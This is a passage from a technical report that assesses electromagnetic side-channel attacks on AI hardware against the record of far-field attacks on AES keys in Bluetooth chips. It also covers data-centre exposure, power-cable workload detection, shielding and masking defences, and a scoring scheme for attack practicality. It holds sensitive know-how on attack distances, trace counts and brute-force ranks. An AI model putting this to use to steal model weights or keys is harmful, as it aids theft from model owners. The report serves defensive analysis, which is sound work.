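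Nvidia has given more specific advice about a similar leak through software. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) describes an earlier attack called Energon, in which an ordinary program uses readings of a GPU's power use and temperature to work out the family and settings of a language model running on it. Nvidia recommended turning off those readings on GPUs shared by several customers or set up for confidential work. An operator can do that with a configuration change, but can't turn off a card's radio emissions.

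## What happened when far-field attacks on encryption left the laboratory

Researchers were stealing encryption keys by radio before they tried to steal AI models. Most of this work targets AES, whose 128-bit version has a 16-byte key. An attacker can work out each byte separately by testing its 256 possible values, much as they would recover a weight in a correlation attack.

*TEMPEST attacks against AES*, a 2017 report by the Dutch security company Fox-IT, describes recovering 256-bit keys from ordinary electromagnetic leakage in 50 seconds at 30 cm and in five minutes at 1 metre. The 1-metre attack needed favourable conditions, and in realistic surroundings the limit was 30 cm. A series of attacks beginning in 2018 reached much farther because the target's own radio transmitted the leakage.

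### A chip that broadcasts its own leakage

Manufacturers of small wireless devices often put the processor and the radio on one piece of silicon to save money and space. Camurati, Poeplau and colleagues (2018) found in *Screaming Channels* that electrical noise from the processor can cross the silicon into the radio's circuits. The radio amplifies that noise and broadcasts it along with the intended transmission. Leakage that is normally usable only within a few millimetres of such a chip can then travel for metres.

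The researchers' main target was the nRF52832, a common Bluetooth chip. In an anechoic chamber, a room lined to absorb radio reflections, they recovered the whole key from 10 metres away. They used 1,428 averaged traces, each combining 500 recordings of the same encryption. (One passage of the paper says 428, but its results table and a later paper by members of the team give 1,428.) In an ordinary office, with Wi-Fi and phones in use, they needed 52,589 averaged traces, about 37 times as many, at only 1 metre.

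Two years later, Camurati, Francillon and Standaert recovered a key from 15 metres away in an office (*Understanding Screaming Channels*, 2020). They used a dish antenna and had the chip repeat each of 5,000 encryptions 1,000 times. More than five months earlier, they had measured how a different chip of the same model leaks, using a cable connection. An attacker could therefore do this profiling at home, in good conditions, and later use the results against the target.

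The attack was still delicate, and the team needed several attempts to collect good enough recordings at 15 metres. At 34 metres they detected the leak with a t-test but didn't recover a key, and at 60 metres they could see the ten rounds of AES in the signal.

### How brute force helps

The analysis at 15 metres didn't identify the key outright. It put the correct key among the top 2²³, or about eight million, and a computer then tried them one by one, which takes seconds. This final search can replace a great deal of recording. When the 2020 team reanalysed the 2018 recordings from the anechoic chamber, the rank of the correct key depended on the number of averaged traces as follows:

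| Averaged traces | Rank of the correct key |
|---|---|
| 1,775 | 0 |
| 100 | About 2²³ |
| 15 | About 2³¹ |

A laptop can search 2³¹ keys in minutes, so brute force reduced the recording needed by a factor of more than 100.

### From millions of encryptions to hundreds

*Far Field EM Side-Channel Attack on AES Using Deep Learning* (2020) reports using a neural network trained to recognise the leakage to recover the key at 15 metres from under 10,000 traces, without repeating any encryption. Seven months later, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2021) cut the number of traces to 341 in *Advanced Far Field EM Side-Channel Attack on AES*. In 2025, Guillaume and colleagues extended the range to 30 metres by recording on two frequencies at once.

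| Year | Distance | Surroundings | Encryptions needed | Recovered | Repetitions of each encryption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 10 m | Anechoic chamber | 714,000 | Whole key | 500 |
| 2018 | 1 m | Office | 26 million | Whole key | 500 |
| 2020 | 15 m | Office | 5 million | Whole key, after up to 2²³ guesses | 1,000 |
| 2020 | 15 m | Office | Under 10,000 | One byte | None |
| 2021 | 15 m | Office corridor | 341 | One byte | None |
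| 2025 | 30 m | Best frequency free of interference | Half as many as with one frequency | Whole key, after up to 2³⁹ guesses | 50 |

In every case, the researchers had also programmed the chip to encrypt while transmitting, and they knew the data it was encrypting or the encrypted output.

The 2021 paper's abstract says the network can extract "the AES key" from fewer than 500 traces, but the experiments recovered only one of the key's 16 bytes. The earlier deep-learning figure, which Wang and colleagues give more exactly as 9,954 traces, is also for a single byte.

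Recovering a whole key would probably take more than 341 traces, but not 16 times as many, because every trace contains the leakage from all 16 bytes. The team shuffled the traces 100 times and counted the attack as successful once the correct value ranked first in most shuffles. If each byte had a 50% chance of being right, independently of the others, all 16 would be right about once in 65,000 attempts. Brute force could correct some errors, but the paper doesn't test this.

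The figure of 341 is also optimistic. The team saved many versions of their network during training and reported the one that did best on the target devices, which an attacker couldn't identify without knowing the key.

Even so, the fall from 9,954 to 341 is a large improvement on the same model of chip at the same distance. The team attribute most of it to training on clean recordings made through a cable, with a little artificial noise added. Attacking the last round of AES instead of the first reduced the number at least threefold, but the last-round signal was also stronger, which may explain part of the reduction. The team had recorded the two rounds months apart, and the equipment may have been in a different position.

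The much larger drop from 5 million encryptions is less meaningful because it compares a whole key with one byte and also reflects the decision to stop repeating encryptions. The 2020 neural network needed 367,000 encryptions (367 traces, each averaged over 1,000 repetitions) to do what it could do with 9,954 unrepeated ones. Recordings of varied data were more useful to the network than cleaner recordings of the same data.

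### A limit that more traces didn't overcome

At 30 metres, the two-frequency attack by Guillaume and colleagues placed the correct key among the 2³⁹ most likely candidates, which their four-core computer could search in about a day.

At 15 metres, the team found a limit to what more recordings can achieve. They supposed that interference had made the best frequency unusable and recorded on two others. One needed 205,000 recordings to bring the key rank down to about 2³², and the other needed 343,000. Combining them reduced the number to 68,000 encryptions. But the rank then stayed near 2³² however many recordings the team added, even with the frequencies combined. They suspect that these frequencies carry no information about some bits of the key.

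The plateau hardly matters for AES, because the researchers' computer could search 2³² keys in five minutes, but it would matter much more for a secret that an attacker can't find by brute force.

The team also tried to reproduce the 2020 attack at 15 metres, using the same frequency and number of averaged traces. The rank fell quickly and then levelled off, whereas in the original experiment it kept falling slowly. The team thinks another transmitter was probably interfering. Two competent teams with the same model of chip can therefore get different results just because they work in different buildings.

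### Attacking real Bluetooth software

Ordinary products don't encrypt and transmit continuously, which makes them less convenient targets than a chip that does. The 2020 team made a first attempt at a more realistic attack using Eddystone, Google's format for small Bluetooth beacons. When someone asks to unlock a beacon, it encrypts a new random number, so an attacker can trigger encryptions by repeatedly asking to unlock it.

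Camurati and colleagues recovered the key from the chip manufacturer's unmodified demonstration software, using 33,000 unrepeated traces. They describe this as showing a real threat to real systems, but they recorded the signal through a cable and profiled the same device they attacked. The result shows that the software leaks, but not that anyone could exploit the leak from across a room.

In *BlueScream*, Ayoub, Cayre and colleagues (2024) used an antenna to attack Bluetooth Low Energy itself. Two paired devices share a long-term key, and each time they connect they use AES to derive a temporary key from it. An attacker who learns the long-term key can decrypt recorded conversations between the devices, including earlier ones. To collect traces, the attacker poses as one of the devices and connects repeatedly, making the other run AES with the long-term key each time.

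The radio also has to be transmitting during the step of AES that the team attacked, which lasts about 10 microseconds. Bluetooth devices keep their transmissions short to save power, so the team sent extra requests that the device had to answer. This increased the time during which it leaked from 108 microseconds to as much as 234. The team also had to limit Bluetooth's hopping between frequencies. Both methods comply with the Bluetooth standard, so the team didn't need to change the target's software.

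The team tested a modified version of the target's firmware, the software built into the device, and a stock version based on an open-source Bluetooth package. Their main results were:

| Firmware | Surroundings | Distance | Traces | Rank of the correct key | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modified | Office | 1.2 m | 16,000 | 2²⁷ | Key found in 12 seconds |
| Stock | Anechoic box | 10 cm | 16,000 | 2³⁴ | Key found in 1.5 hours |
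| Stock | Office | 1.2 m | 40,000 | 2⁶⁰ | Key not found |

With the stock firmware in the office, doubling the number of traces from 20,000 to 40,000 had not changed the rank. The team attribute this to noise in the profile. They could not average the noise away because the stock firmware changes part of the data at every connection. The modified firmware let them repeat each encryption 300 times while profiling and average out most of it.

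A clean profile made on the attacker's own device with modified firmware didn't work against the stock version, because small differences in the software or the recording equipment changed the leakage too much. The 2020 team had reused profiles across devices, distances and months, but their chips ran the same simple program each time.

A rank of 2⁶⁰ still leaves far fewer keys to try than the 2¹²⁸ possible ones. Searching 2⁶⁰ keys would take about 5,700 years on the computer that Guillaume and colleagues used, or about seven months on ten thousand such computers. That is beyond most attackers and would cost more than most Bluetooth keys are worth.

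Even the stock test made the attack easier. The Bluetooth package would normally use the nRF52832's dedicated encryption circuit, but the team used encryption software instead because it leaks more. Ayoub and colleagues knew of no successful screaming-channel attack on encryption hardware. The 2020 team had tried with 100 million encryptions but couldn't narrow down the key enough to search for it.

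Ordinary software settings can also make the attack harder. Camurati and colleagues set the compiler, which turns source code into instructions for the chip, to optimise the AES program for speed, and the correlation fell by a factor of about 15. By the usual rule, the number of traces needed grows with the inverse square of the correlation, so the attack would need about 225 times as many.

Six years after screaming channels were discovered, a team that included one of the discoverers could not recover a key from stock Bluetooth software at 1.2 metres in an office. Ayoub and colleagues say the attack must improve before it is a fully realistic threat.

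### What this suggests about AI chips

The AES precedent is a reason for defenders not to assume that an attack will always need a large number of traces. The far-field attack on a Llama weight used 2 million traces, but better analysis could sharply reduce that number with the same antenna and target. A neural network trained to recognise the leakage might do this, as one did for AES.

BlueScream failed in the office because the signal was noisy, the device transmitted only briefly, and profiles built on one version of the software did not work on another. Needing fewer traces in the laboratory doesn't solve these problems, and experiments on AI chips have yet to involve most of them together. A tenfold reduction in traces on a device the researchers control would therefore be little help in predicting how soon someone could attack a device they don't control.

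The evidence from encryption is also narrower than the number of papers suggests, because all of the screaming-channel attacks described here used the same chip, the nRF52832. The 2018 team saw signs of similar leakage from other manufacturers' chips but did not recover a key from them.

#### No built-in transmitter

A GPU doesn't have a radio on the same chip to amplify its leakage, so Fox-IT's attack is a closer comparison than the attacks at 15 and 30 metres. GPUs use far more power than small microcontrollers, but ModelSpy recovered layers, not weights, from several metres away.

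The transmitter also makes profiling easier. Camurati and colleagues found that the relationship between the data and the signal stayed much the same at different distances. They contrast this with a 2010 experiment by Meynard and colleagues on ordinary leakage from an FPGA, in which the standard leakage model became less and less accurate more than 5 cm from the chip. An attacker may therefore have to profile a GPU at about the distance of the planned attack, where the recordings are noisier.

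The comparison is closer for a small neural network running on a Bluetooth chip, because the chip's radio could broadcast leakage from the network just as it does from AES.

#### Many calculations at once

AES software usually processes one byte at a time. In BlueScream, the vulnerable step took about 10 microseconds for 16 bytes, or about 40 clock cycles per byte at 64 MHz. A receiver taking 5 million samples a second, as in the 2018 experiments, gets about three samples per byte. In the far-field weight experiment, by contrast, the signals from more than a million multiplications could blur together.

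In this respect, a GPU's arithmetic circuits are more like the Bluetooth chip's encryption hardware, which has so far resisted these attacks, than like the software that researchers broke.

#### Millions of secrets instead of 16

An attack that gets each secret value right 99% of the time, independently, would recover all 16 bytes of an AES key 85% of the time. Against the adapter with 3.4 million weights discussed earlier, the same attack would get about 34,000 weights wrong.

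A single wrong bit makes an AES key useless, but an AI model might still work with many errors if most were small, like the approximate copies in the close-range simulations.

#### No final check by brute force

Probably the most important difference is that an attacker can check a guessed AES key at once if they have a piece of encrypted data whose contents they can predict. BlueScream's attacker gets such data from Bluetooth traffic. The side channel therefore only has to narrow the possible keys to a number that a computer can search.

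A thief has no such test for weights. With access to the original model, the thief could compare its answers with the copy's, but one wrong weight might change the answers too little to notice. Trying every combination also soon becomes impossible. Two candidates for each of just 39 weights make 2³⁹ combinations, which would take the computer in the 2025 experiments a day to try even if testing a model were as quick as testing a key.

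A plateau like the one at 15 metres would therefore be a serious obstacle. A rank of 2³² is equivalent to missing two bits of each byte in an AES key, which brute force can find in minutes. Missing two bits of each of the adapter's weights would leave almost 7 million bits unknown, so the thief would have to improve the copy another way, perhaps by training it on the original model's answers.

#### Weights don't expire

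Model weights are harder to protect than encryption keys in one respect, because their owner can't replace them every few hours. Ayoub and colleagues recommend changing keys frequently and limiting how often a device accepts connections, so that an attacker can't collect enough traces before the key changes. A model's owner can limit queries from one customer, but a busy server runs the same weights all day for its other customers, so an attacker can collect traces without sending any queries. Replacing a stolen key also protects new messages, whereas a stolen model keeps working even after its owner replaces the original.

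## Offices, edge devices and data centres as targets

How well an attacker can spy on an AI model with an antenna depends on where the machine is as well as on its chip. An office workstation, a computer in a car or lamp post and a rack in a data centre differ in how close an attacker can get, how long they can stay and what else is running nearby. In the table, "measured" means measured with an antenna at a distance, unless noted otherwise.

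| Condition | Office workstation | Vehicle or roadside device | Data-centre rack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | A few metres: measured | A few metres: only argued | Tens of metres from the street, under a metre from the next rack: only argued |
| Enclosure | PC case and wall: measured | Car body or weatherproof box: not measured | Server case, rack and building: not measured |
| Chips running at once | Usually one: measured | One or a few: measured only with a probe at the chip | Eight or more in a server, thousands in a hall: not measured |
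| Batches | One user's work: measured | Often one camera frame: measured only on desktop cards | Many customers' requests: measured only with copies of one input, on a desktop card |
| Clock speed | Changes with load: measured | Changes with load: measured only at the chip | Changes with load and power limits: not measured |
| Attacker's knowledge of inputs | Usually none | Approximate | Their own requests only |
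| Time available | Days | Under a second if the target drives past, days if it is fixed | Months, if nobody finds the receiver |

### Office workstations

ModelSpy worked through walls, near a Wi-Fi router and with its receiver in a backpack, so solid evidence supports the office scenario. Xiao and colleagues also tested it when neighbouring steps, such as an addition and an activation, were merged into one, as is common in deployed software. They trained the system to recognise merged steps as types of their own, and it lost little accuracy, although it sometimes misidentified normalisation layers.

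In ModelSpy's example, the attacker poses as a maintenance worker and walks along the corridor outside an AI company's office. If the GPU is 3 metres from the corridor and the attack's range is 6 metres, someone walking at 1.4 metres a second is in range for about seven seconds. That is more than enough time, because ModelSpy needs only a single run, which takes about 0.12 seconds. But the published accuracy figures are for fixed distances, and reflections would change as the attacker walked.

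An attacker who rents the office next door avoids that problem and would have the 11 hours of recording time that the far-field weight attack needs. But that attack, unlike ModelSpy, also requires the attacker to send prompts to the target, which they still couldn't do on a stranger's workstation.

Office machines also rarely hold the most valuable models. An RTX 4090 has 24 GB of memory, while IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* describes frontier model weights as terabytes in size. A workstation is more likely to hold a prototype, a small model or a customised open one.

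### Vehicles and roadside devices

Xiao and colleagues argue that AI hardware in lamp posts and other street furniture would fall within ModelSpy's range, and that an attacker outdoors could use a larger antenna. That is plausible, but they took their measurements from desktop graphics cards. Researchers have attacked small boards such as the Jetson and the Raspberry Pi only with probes at the chip or against the board, and nobody appears to have published a test from metres away on such a board while it runs an AI model. The Jetson Orin Nano draws at most about 25 watts, compared with up to 450 for an RTX 4090, so the Jetson's emissions are probably weaker.

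A car travelling at 50 km/h stays within six metres of a roadside antenna for less than a second, enough time for a system running at 30 camera frames a second to process about 26 frames. The far-field weight attack used two million traces. At one trace per frame, collecting that many would take more than 18 hours of driving.

An attacker can partly control what a camera captures, perhaps by holding up a picture. But Kraken's close-range attack set three of every four inputs to exactly zero, and lighting and sensor noise would make that very difficult to do through a camera.

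Mass-produced devices are easier to attack up close. If every car of one type carries the same AI model, an attacker can buy a car, or just its computer, and put a probe on the chip for as long as they like. Far-field attacks matter more for devices that an attacker can't buy, or for equipment whose AI model is unique to one site.

### Data centres

No one appears to have published a far-field measurement of a data-centre accelerator, even one that only detects whether the chip is busy. Claims about how vulnerable these machines are to far-field attacks are therefore extrapolated from consumer cards.

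Distance protects a data centre from an attacker in the street, but many companies rent space in shared buildings, where another customer's equipment may be in the next rack. A technician could also leave a receiver behind.

The number of chips is probably a bigger obstacle. Xiao and colleagues suggest using several antennas to separate the signals of several GPUs. As a rule of thumb, an antenna system can separate two sources if the angle between them, in radians, is at least the wavelength divided by the system's width. Two cards 10 cm apart are 0.02 radians apart when seen from five metres. At 5 GHz, where the wavelength is 6 cm, separating them would require a system about 3 metres wide. Reflections from metal racks would make separating the signals harder.

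Whether an attacker needs to separate the cards' signals depends on how the operator has divided the model. If each card runs different layers, the signals overlap and obscure one another. If each card runs a slice of every layer, the cards move from layer to layer together, and their combined signal might show the layers more clearly than a single card's would. Nobody has tested either arrangement at a distance.

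Mixed batches would hinder an attack on the weights much more. If the correlation attack by Horvath and colleagues, like their leakage tests, relied on a batch of 32 copies of one input, a customer with only one request in a batch of 32 could predict a part of the signal with just 1/32 of the amplitude. The number of traces needed grows with the inverse square of the amplitude, so the attack would need 1,024 times as many. Recording them would take about 1.3 years instead of 11 hours, and many operators would replace the model before then.

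Batch sizes in a data centre also change constantly as requests arrive and finish, and the clock speed may change with them, as it did on the RTX 4090. An attacker would have to sort recordings by clock speed and batch size before combining them.

### What a sensor on the power cable reveals

The closest published measurements of data-centre hardware come from sensors clamped around a power cable. This work is meant to help inspectors check compliance with future agreements on AI, for example by confirming that a company isn't secretly training a model on chips declared for other work.

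*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) reports 23.4 hours of recordings of the current drawn by one Nvidia H200, a data-centre GPU. Kimpson trained a detector only on permitted work, in which a small language model read prompts, generated text or sat idle. The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained prohibited training, including training disguised in five ways. Running continuously, it caught all 188 scored episodes of training hidden among permitted work, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

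An alarm shows only that the GPU is doing something unlike the declared work, and the detector also flagged ordinary non-AI computing. The detector also depends on examples that really come from the declared work. When Kimpson added 18 windows of training to the 340 windows that set the alarm threshold, the detector caught none of the best-hidden training.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) used 930 five-second recordings of an H200's supply current to distinguish training, inference and non-AI computing with 97% accuracy, even for models absent from the detector's training data. Training stands out because the GPU's power draw dips briefly each time it updates the weights.

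These results show that the kind of work is easy to identify from the cable, but they do not show whether weights can be recovered at a distance. Gargiulo and Kulp found that most of the useful signal lies below 20 kHz. Their method still worked well when they kept only one sample in 256, or about one every 26 microseconds. An H200 can do billions of multiplications in that time.

A 20 kHz signal has a wavelength of 15 km, so a power cable makes a very poor antenna for it. To travel far, the signal would have to modulate a higher-frequency carrier, as the pattern of layers does in ModelSpy. An attacker with an antenna might therefore be able to tell training from inference on an H200 from across a room, but nobody has published a test of this.

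### Transmitting at the target

In the attacks on AI hardware described so far, the attacker only picks up signals that the hardware already emits. Recent work on other devices shows that an attacker can sometimes create a stronger leak by transmitting a radio wave at the target.

Yan, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Injected and Leaked*, used this method to recover intelligible audio from headphones up to 30 metres away. It relies on parts such as amplifiers and power converters, whose output isn't exactly proportional to their input. If a secret signal s and an incoming wave c both reach such a part, its output contains a small amount of

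(s + c)² = s² + 2sc + c²

The middle term is the secret carried on the attacker's wave. The attacker can strengthen the leak by transmitting a stronger wave, whereas a passive attacker is limited to what the target emits. When the team listened to individual components without transmitting, they found no trace of the secret at any frequency up to 2 GHz.

This work covers slow signals such as speech, and its published tests don't include AI chips. But GPUs have power converters, and the supply-current signal that reveals what kind of work a GPU is doing is in the same frequency range as speech. Transmitting might therefore expose a GPU's workload from farther away than passive measurements suggest. The signals from individual weights are far faster and weaker, and this work gives no evidence about them.

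The method also has drawbacks for the attacker. The wave has to travel to the target and back, so the returning signal's power falls with the fourth power of distance, and doubling the distance requires transmitting 16 times as much power. A defender can also detect the transmission, which isn't possible with an antenna that only listens.

### Shielding and distance

Horvath and colleagues say that metal shielding would prevent far-field leakage without any change to the software, but they don't test this. An ordinary metal case isn't enough. Zhan and colleagues identified websites from six metres away even though the AMD card was in an all-metal PC case.

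Gaps may explain that result. For a single opening whose longest side is L, engineers estimate the shielding in decibels as

S = 20 log₁₀(λ / 2L)

where λ is the wavelength. At 5 GHz, a 3 mm hole gives 20 dB, which means that 1% of the power gets through. A 3 cm gap gives no protection at all, and the opening for a missing expansion card is longer than that. Servers need a great deal of cooling air, so their enclosures have many holes, and every cable that passes through the metal can carry signals out unless it has a filter. These needs account for much of the cost of good shielding.

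A 40 dB shield cuts the signal's power by a factor of 10,000, the same effect as moving the antenna 100 times as far away. ModelSpy's range would shrink from 6 m to 6 cm. If receiver noise dominates, the weight attack would need almost 13 years of recording instead of 11 hours.

Shielding helps less if most of the noise comes from the chip, because the shield weakens that noise along with the signal. In the earlier example, where chip noise was 100 times the receiver noise at one metre, 40 dB of shielding would raise the number of traces needed only a hundredfold, from 28,000 to 2.8 million.

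Shields also work better at some frequencies than at others. Awal and Rahman (2026), in *ShieldBypass*, covered a small processor with three kinds of shielding material that defeated passive listening. When they sent radio waves at it, using frequencies the shields weren't designed to block, the reflections still showed which of three programs was running. Their probe was just outside the shield, and the programs were very different. One idled, one blinked a light and one did heavy arithmetic. The experiment is a good reason to test shielding over a wide range of frequencies and with a transmitter as well as a receiver, but it is not evidence that an attacker could read a shielded GPU from across a room.

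Keeping strangers at a distance is simpler and also works against attacks nobody has thought of yet. The distance has to allow for better equipment, such as the dish antenna that extended ModelSpy's range beyond ten metres. This requires extra floor space, which is a modest demand for a company with its own building but may be impractical in a shared one.

### Hiding the signal

Xiao and colleagues suggest running dummy models alongside the real one, so that an eavesdropper receives a mixture of their layers, but warn that this could make each answer take much longer. Gargiulo and Kulp tried a related disguise, making training look like inference, in some cases by mixing in decoy work. Their four methods slowed training by between 28% and 69%, and an improved detector still caught at least 98% of it. Hiding the order of a network's layers is a different task, but the result suggests that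 dummy work can slow a system substantially without reliably hiding what it is doing.

Jamming masks the signal with radio noise. The Wi-Fi router in ModelSpy's tests acted as a weak jammer but made a noticeable difference only at a distance of one metre. The leak extends from 5 to 6 GHz, so a jammer would have to cover that whole range. Xiao and colleagues point out that this would disrupt Wi-Fi.

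Masking and shuffling protect weights by changing the calculation. Masking combines data with random values so that the leakage doesn't depend on the secret, according to *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (2024). For instance, to multiply an input x by a secret weight of 3, a chip could pick a random number such as 7, calculate 10x and 7x, and subtract. If it picks a new number each time, neither product reveals the weight by itself.

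Masking doubles the multiplications. It can also double the data the chip fetches from memory, which might halve the model's speed because, as Kimpson notes, memory bandwidth limits how fast a model generates text. Steps such as replacing negative numbers with zero are harder to mask than multiplication. An attacker can also combine the leakage from the two products, although this usually takes many more traces. Masking does little to hide the architecture, because the layers still run in the same order.

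Shuffling performs the multiplications in a random order, so the attacker doesn't know when to look for a particular weight. Small changes in order may not help against a distant attacker. The receiver in the far-field weight experiment merged everything that happened within about half a microsecond, so shuffling within that period would barely change the recording. Shuffling would have to move operations much further in time to be useful, which could slow a GPU considerably because GPUs rely on fetching data in a predictable order.

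Horvath and colleagues recommend masking and shuffling mainly against attackers with a probe at the chip. Shielding is the better choice against far-field attacks because it protects both the architecture and the weights without slowing the model down.

### What security plans say about emissions

Governments have worried for decades about signals leaking from equipment. TEMPEST is the US government's name for spying on these emissions and for the rules that protect against it. Those rules mostly apply to classified work. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, standards for other data centres rarely recommend sufficient controls on emissions.

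RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the best-known plan for protecting frontier models, defines five security levels. It first addresses emissions at level 4, which is intended to stop most standard operations by leading state hacking groups. At that level, machines that hold weights shouldn't share a room with untrusted devices or stand near a thin wall with strangers on the other side. RAND describes this as protection against only "the simplest of TEMPEST attacks". Level 5, which is intended to stop the highest-priority operations of the most capable states, adds measures such as injected noise and time delays.

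*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a draft standard for level 5. It calls for radio shielding and filtered power in the building, based on US rules for rooms that handle classified intelligence, and for shielded racks around the systems that process the most sensitive models. The first draft includes these measures because they take years to plan.

RAND reports that many experts consider it infeasible to leak all of a model's weights through a side channel, because the weights are so large and side channels are so slow. It also found that experts disagreed unusually widely about side-channel attacks in general.

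A more realistic target is the key that encrypts the weights. A 256-bit key is 32 bytes long, while a frontier model can fill terabytes. RAND cites researchers who used $3,000 of equipment to extract decryption keys from outside the room. The thief would still need a copy of the encrypted file. Even so, shielding the machines that handle the keys may matter more than shielding the GPUs.

Encrypting a model's weights doesn't remove the need for shielding. RAND strongly recommends confidential computing, which keeps weights encrypted until they are inside a protected part of the chip. But the chip still has to decrypt them before it can multiply by them, and that multiplication produces the leak.

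### Other ways to steal a model

RAND lists 38 ways to attack a company's model weights, and side channels are one of them. Most of the others have worked against real organisations, but there is no public record of anyone stealing a model by picking up radio emissions from the hardware.

A customer can try to learn about a model through its answers. Researchers have used ordinary paid access to extract one part of several OpenAI models, the matrices that relate tokens to lists of numbers. Experts consulted by RAND disagreed about how hard it would be to extract all the weights this way, with answers ranging from very easy to obviously infeasible. Distillation, which trains a new model to imitate the original's answers, doesn't require the weights. Both methods leave a record that the owner can investigate, but neither requires being near the hardware.

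Insiders and hackers can obtain an exact copy of the weights. The experts RAND consulted broadly agreed that insiders are a significant risk. Someone who can place an antenna one metre from a rack may also be able to attach a sensor to its power cable, plug in a malicious USB device or bribe an administrator. The USB device or the administrator could yield far more than a radio recording.

The comparison could change as companies close the easier routes. IAPS points out that the size of frontier weights makes them harder to send out of a data centre unnoticed. RAND suggests limiting the capacity of outgoing connections so that all the data leaving in a year totals perhaps 5% of the size of the weights. For a one-terabyte model, that is 50 GB a year, or about 1.6 kilobytes a second. Such a limit could stop a hacker with full control of the servers, but it would not affect what an antenna can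 pick up.

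## How to state and grade a practicality claim

Researchers who call a side-channel attack practical often mean that it is easier than earlier attacks, while defenders usually want to know whether a thief could carry it out. The term "end-to-end" is similarly ambiguous. Xiao and colleagues describe an "end-to-end adversarial attack" that runs from the radio recording to a fooled image classifier, but they controlled the target computer. Ayoub and colleagues say they evaluated an end-to-end attack on real-world Bluetooth firmware, but in their abstract they claim to recover a full key only for firmware they had modified.

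### Five levels of claim

A claim is clearer if it states what the researchers recovered and how much help they had. Claims about side channels fall into five levels:

1. A receiver can detect a signal from the target.
2. The signal changes when the secret changes.
3. The attack recovers one value, or a few, with help that a real attacker wouldn't have.
4. The attack recovers something usable in the laboratory.
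5. The attack succeeds end to end on an unmodified target in its normal surroundings, without its operator's help.

Level 3 requires researchers to find a value, whereas at level 2 they choose it themselves. Level 4 requires them to find enough correct values to be worth stealing, and level 5 requires them to give up control of the target.

The table places the main experiments. The levels are judgements, and each applies to one secret under one set of conditions.

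| Study | Secret and conditions | Level | Missing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zajic and colleagues | None: a test loop on an FPGA, 3 m | 1 | A secret to look for |
| Horvath and colleagues | Language-model inputs, far field | 2 | Telling realistic prompts apart |
| Horvath and colleagues | Single language-model weights, 1 m | 3 | Working without seven known weights |
| Horvath and colleagues | One layer of a small network, probe at the chip | 3 | Reaching deeper layers |
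| Liang and colleagues | Layers of two networks, 2 m | 3 | A whole architecture, with measured accuracy |
| Xiao and colleagues | Architecture, 5 m | 4 | Success on a stranger's machine |
| Alhalawani and colleagues | Words from a list of 50, probe at the board | 4 | Working without the board's timing signal |
| Kimpson | Kind of work a GPU is doing, sensor on the power cable | 4 | Reading the signal with an antenna |
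| Wang and colleagues | One byte of an AES key, 15 m | 3 | The other 15 bytes |
| Guillaume and colleagues | A whole AES key, 30 m | 4 | Ordinary firmware |
| Ayoub and colleagues | Bluetooth key, modified firmware, 1.2 m | 4 | Stock firmware in an office |

None of these experiments reaches level 5. ModelSpy belongs at level 4 because the attackers' stand-in models worked well despite errors in its lists of layers, though those errors make the grade debatable.

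Levels for different secrets aren't comparable, so ModelSpy's success with layers doesn't make stealing weights any more practical. The levels also don't measure effort. An attack that works on a stranger's machine could still take a hundred experts a year to carry out.

### How certifiers measure effort

Laboratories that certify security hardware already have a method for grading effort. Under the Common Criteria (2022), an international framework for evaluating security products, they consider five factors:

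- the time an attack takes
- the expertise it needs
- how much the attacker must know about the product's design
- the window of opportunity, meaning how long the attacker needs access and to how many devices
- the equipment

An attacker can often trade one factor for another, for example by using expertise to save time.

The most relevant detailed scoring system covers smartcards, which attackers have targeted with side channels for decades. It appears in *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), from ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency. The points below come from the February 2025 text, but ENISA's web page for the document, *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards* (2024), lists a final text of December 2025 as the version in force.

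ENISA divides an attack into two phases. Identification covers inventing the attack and showing that it works on the product. Exploitation covers repeating it on another copy of the product, usually by a different attacker who has step-by-step instructions. Evaluators score both phases and add the points:

| Factor | Identification | Exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| Time: under an hour / a day / a week / a month | 0 / 1 / 2 / 3 | 0 / 3 / 4 / 6 |
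| Time: over a month / over four months | 5 / 6 | 8 / 10 |
| Expertise: layman / proficient / expert / several kinds of expert | 0 / 2 / 5 / 7 | 0 / 2 / 4 / 6 |
| Design knowledge: public / restricted / sensitive / critical | 0 / 2 / 4 / 6 | 0 / 2 / 3 / 5 |
| Devices needed: under 10 / under 30 / under 100 / over 100 | 0 / 1 / 2 / 3 | 0 / 2 / 4 / 6 |
| Equipment: none / standard / specialised / bespoke | 0 / 1 / 3 / 5 | 0 / 2 / 4 / 6 |
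| Special samples: public / restricted / sensitive / critical | 0 / 2 / 5 / 9 | Not allowed |

A higher total means a harder attack. If the easiest attack on a product scores 16 to 20, the product resists attackers with "Basic" attack potential. Scores of 21 to 24 correspond to "Enhanced-Basic", 25 to 30 to "Moderate", and 31 or more to "High". If the easiest attack scores 15 or less, the product gets no rating.

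Several of ENISA's rules address problems that also arise with AI models.

**Partial results.** An evaluator who recovers a few bytes of a key needn't run the whole attack, but has to show that an attacker could realistically get the rest. By this rule, recovering one weight counts only if there is a believable route to the others.

**Useful lifetime.** An attack is "not practical" if it takes longer than the secret stays useful. ENISA gives the example of a smartcard whose issuer cancels the keys within days of the card being lost, so extracting them in a week is useless. But a key shared by every card may be worth a year's work. A year would be too long to spend stealing a model that its owner replaces every six months, but might be acceptable for one that a carmaker uses for a decade.

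If one master key protects every copy of a product, an attacker who has found it once doesn't need to repeat the attack on other copies. Evaluators then award no exploitation points, which makes the total much lower. A model installed in thousands of identical cars is similar.

Evaluators sometimes speed up testing by using special samples, which are devices containing secrets they already know. They then score the attack both with and without a special sample, and normally the lower total counts. But if the attack is impossible without a special sample and real attackers couldn't get one, the evaluators rate it as not practical.

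### The two attacks, factor by factor

GPUs aren't smartcards, so these scores only illustrate the method. All of them are judgements, and a certification laboratory might disagree.

The ModelSpy column is for an attacker who wants a roughly correct list of layers from an office computer within five metres, and who knows which card and software library the computer uses. The far-field weight column is for an attacker who wants a secret LoRA adapter.

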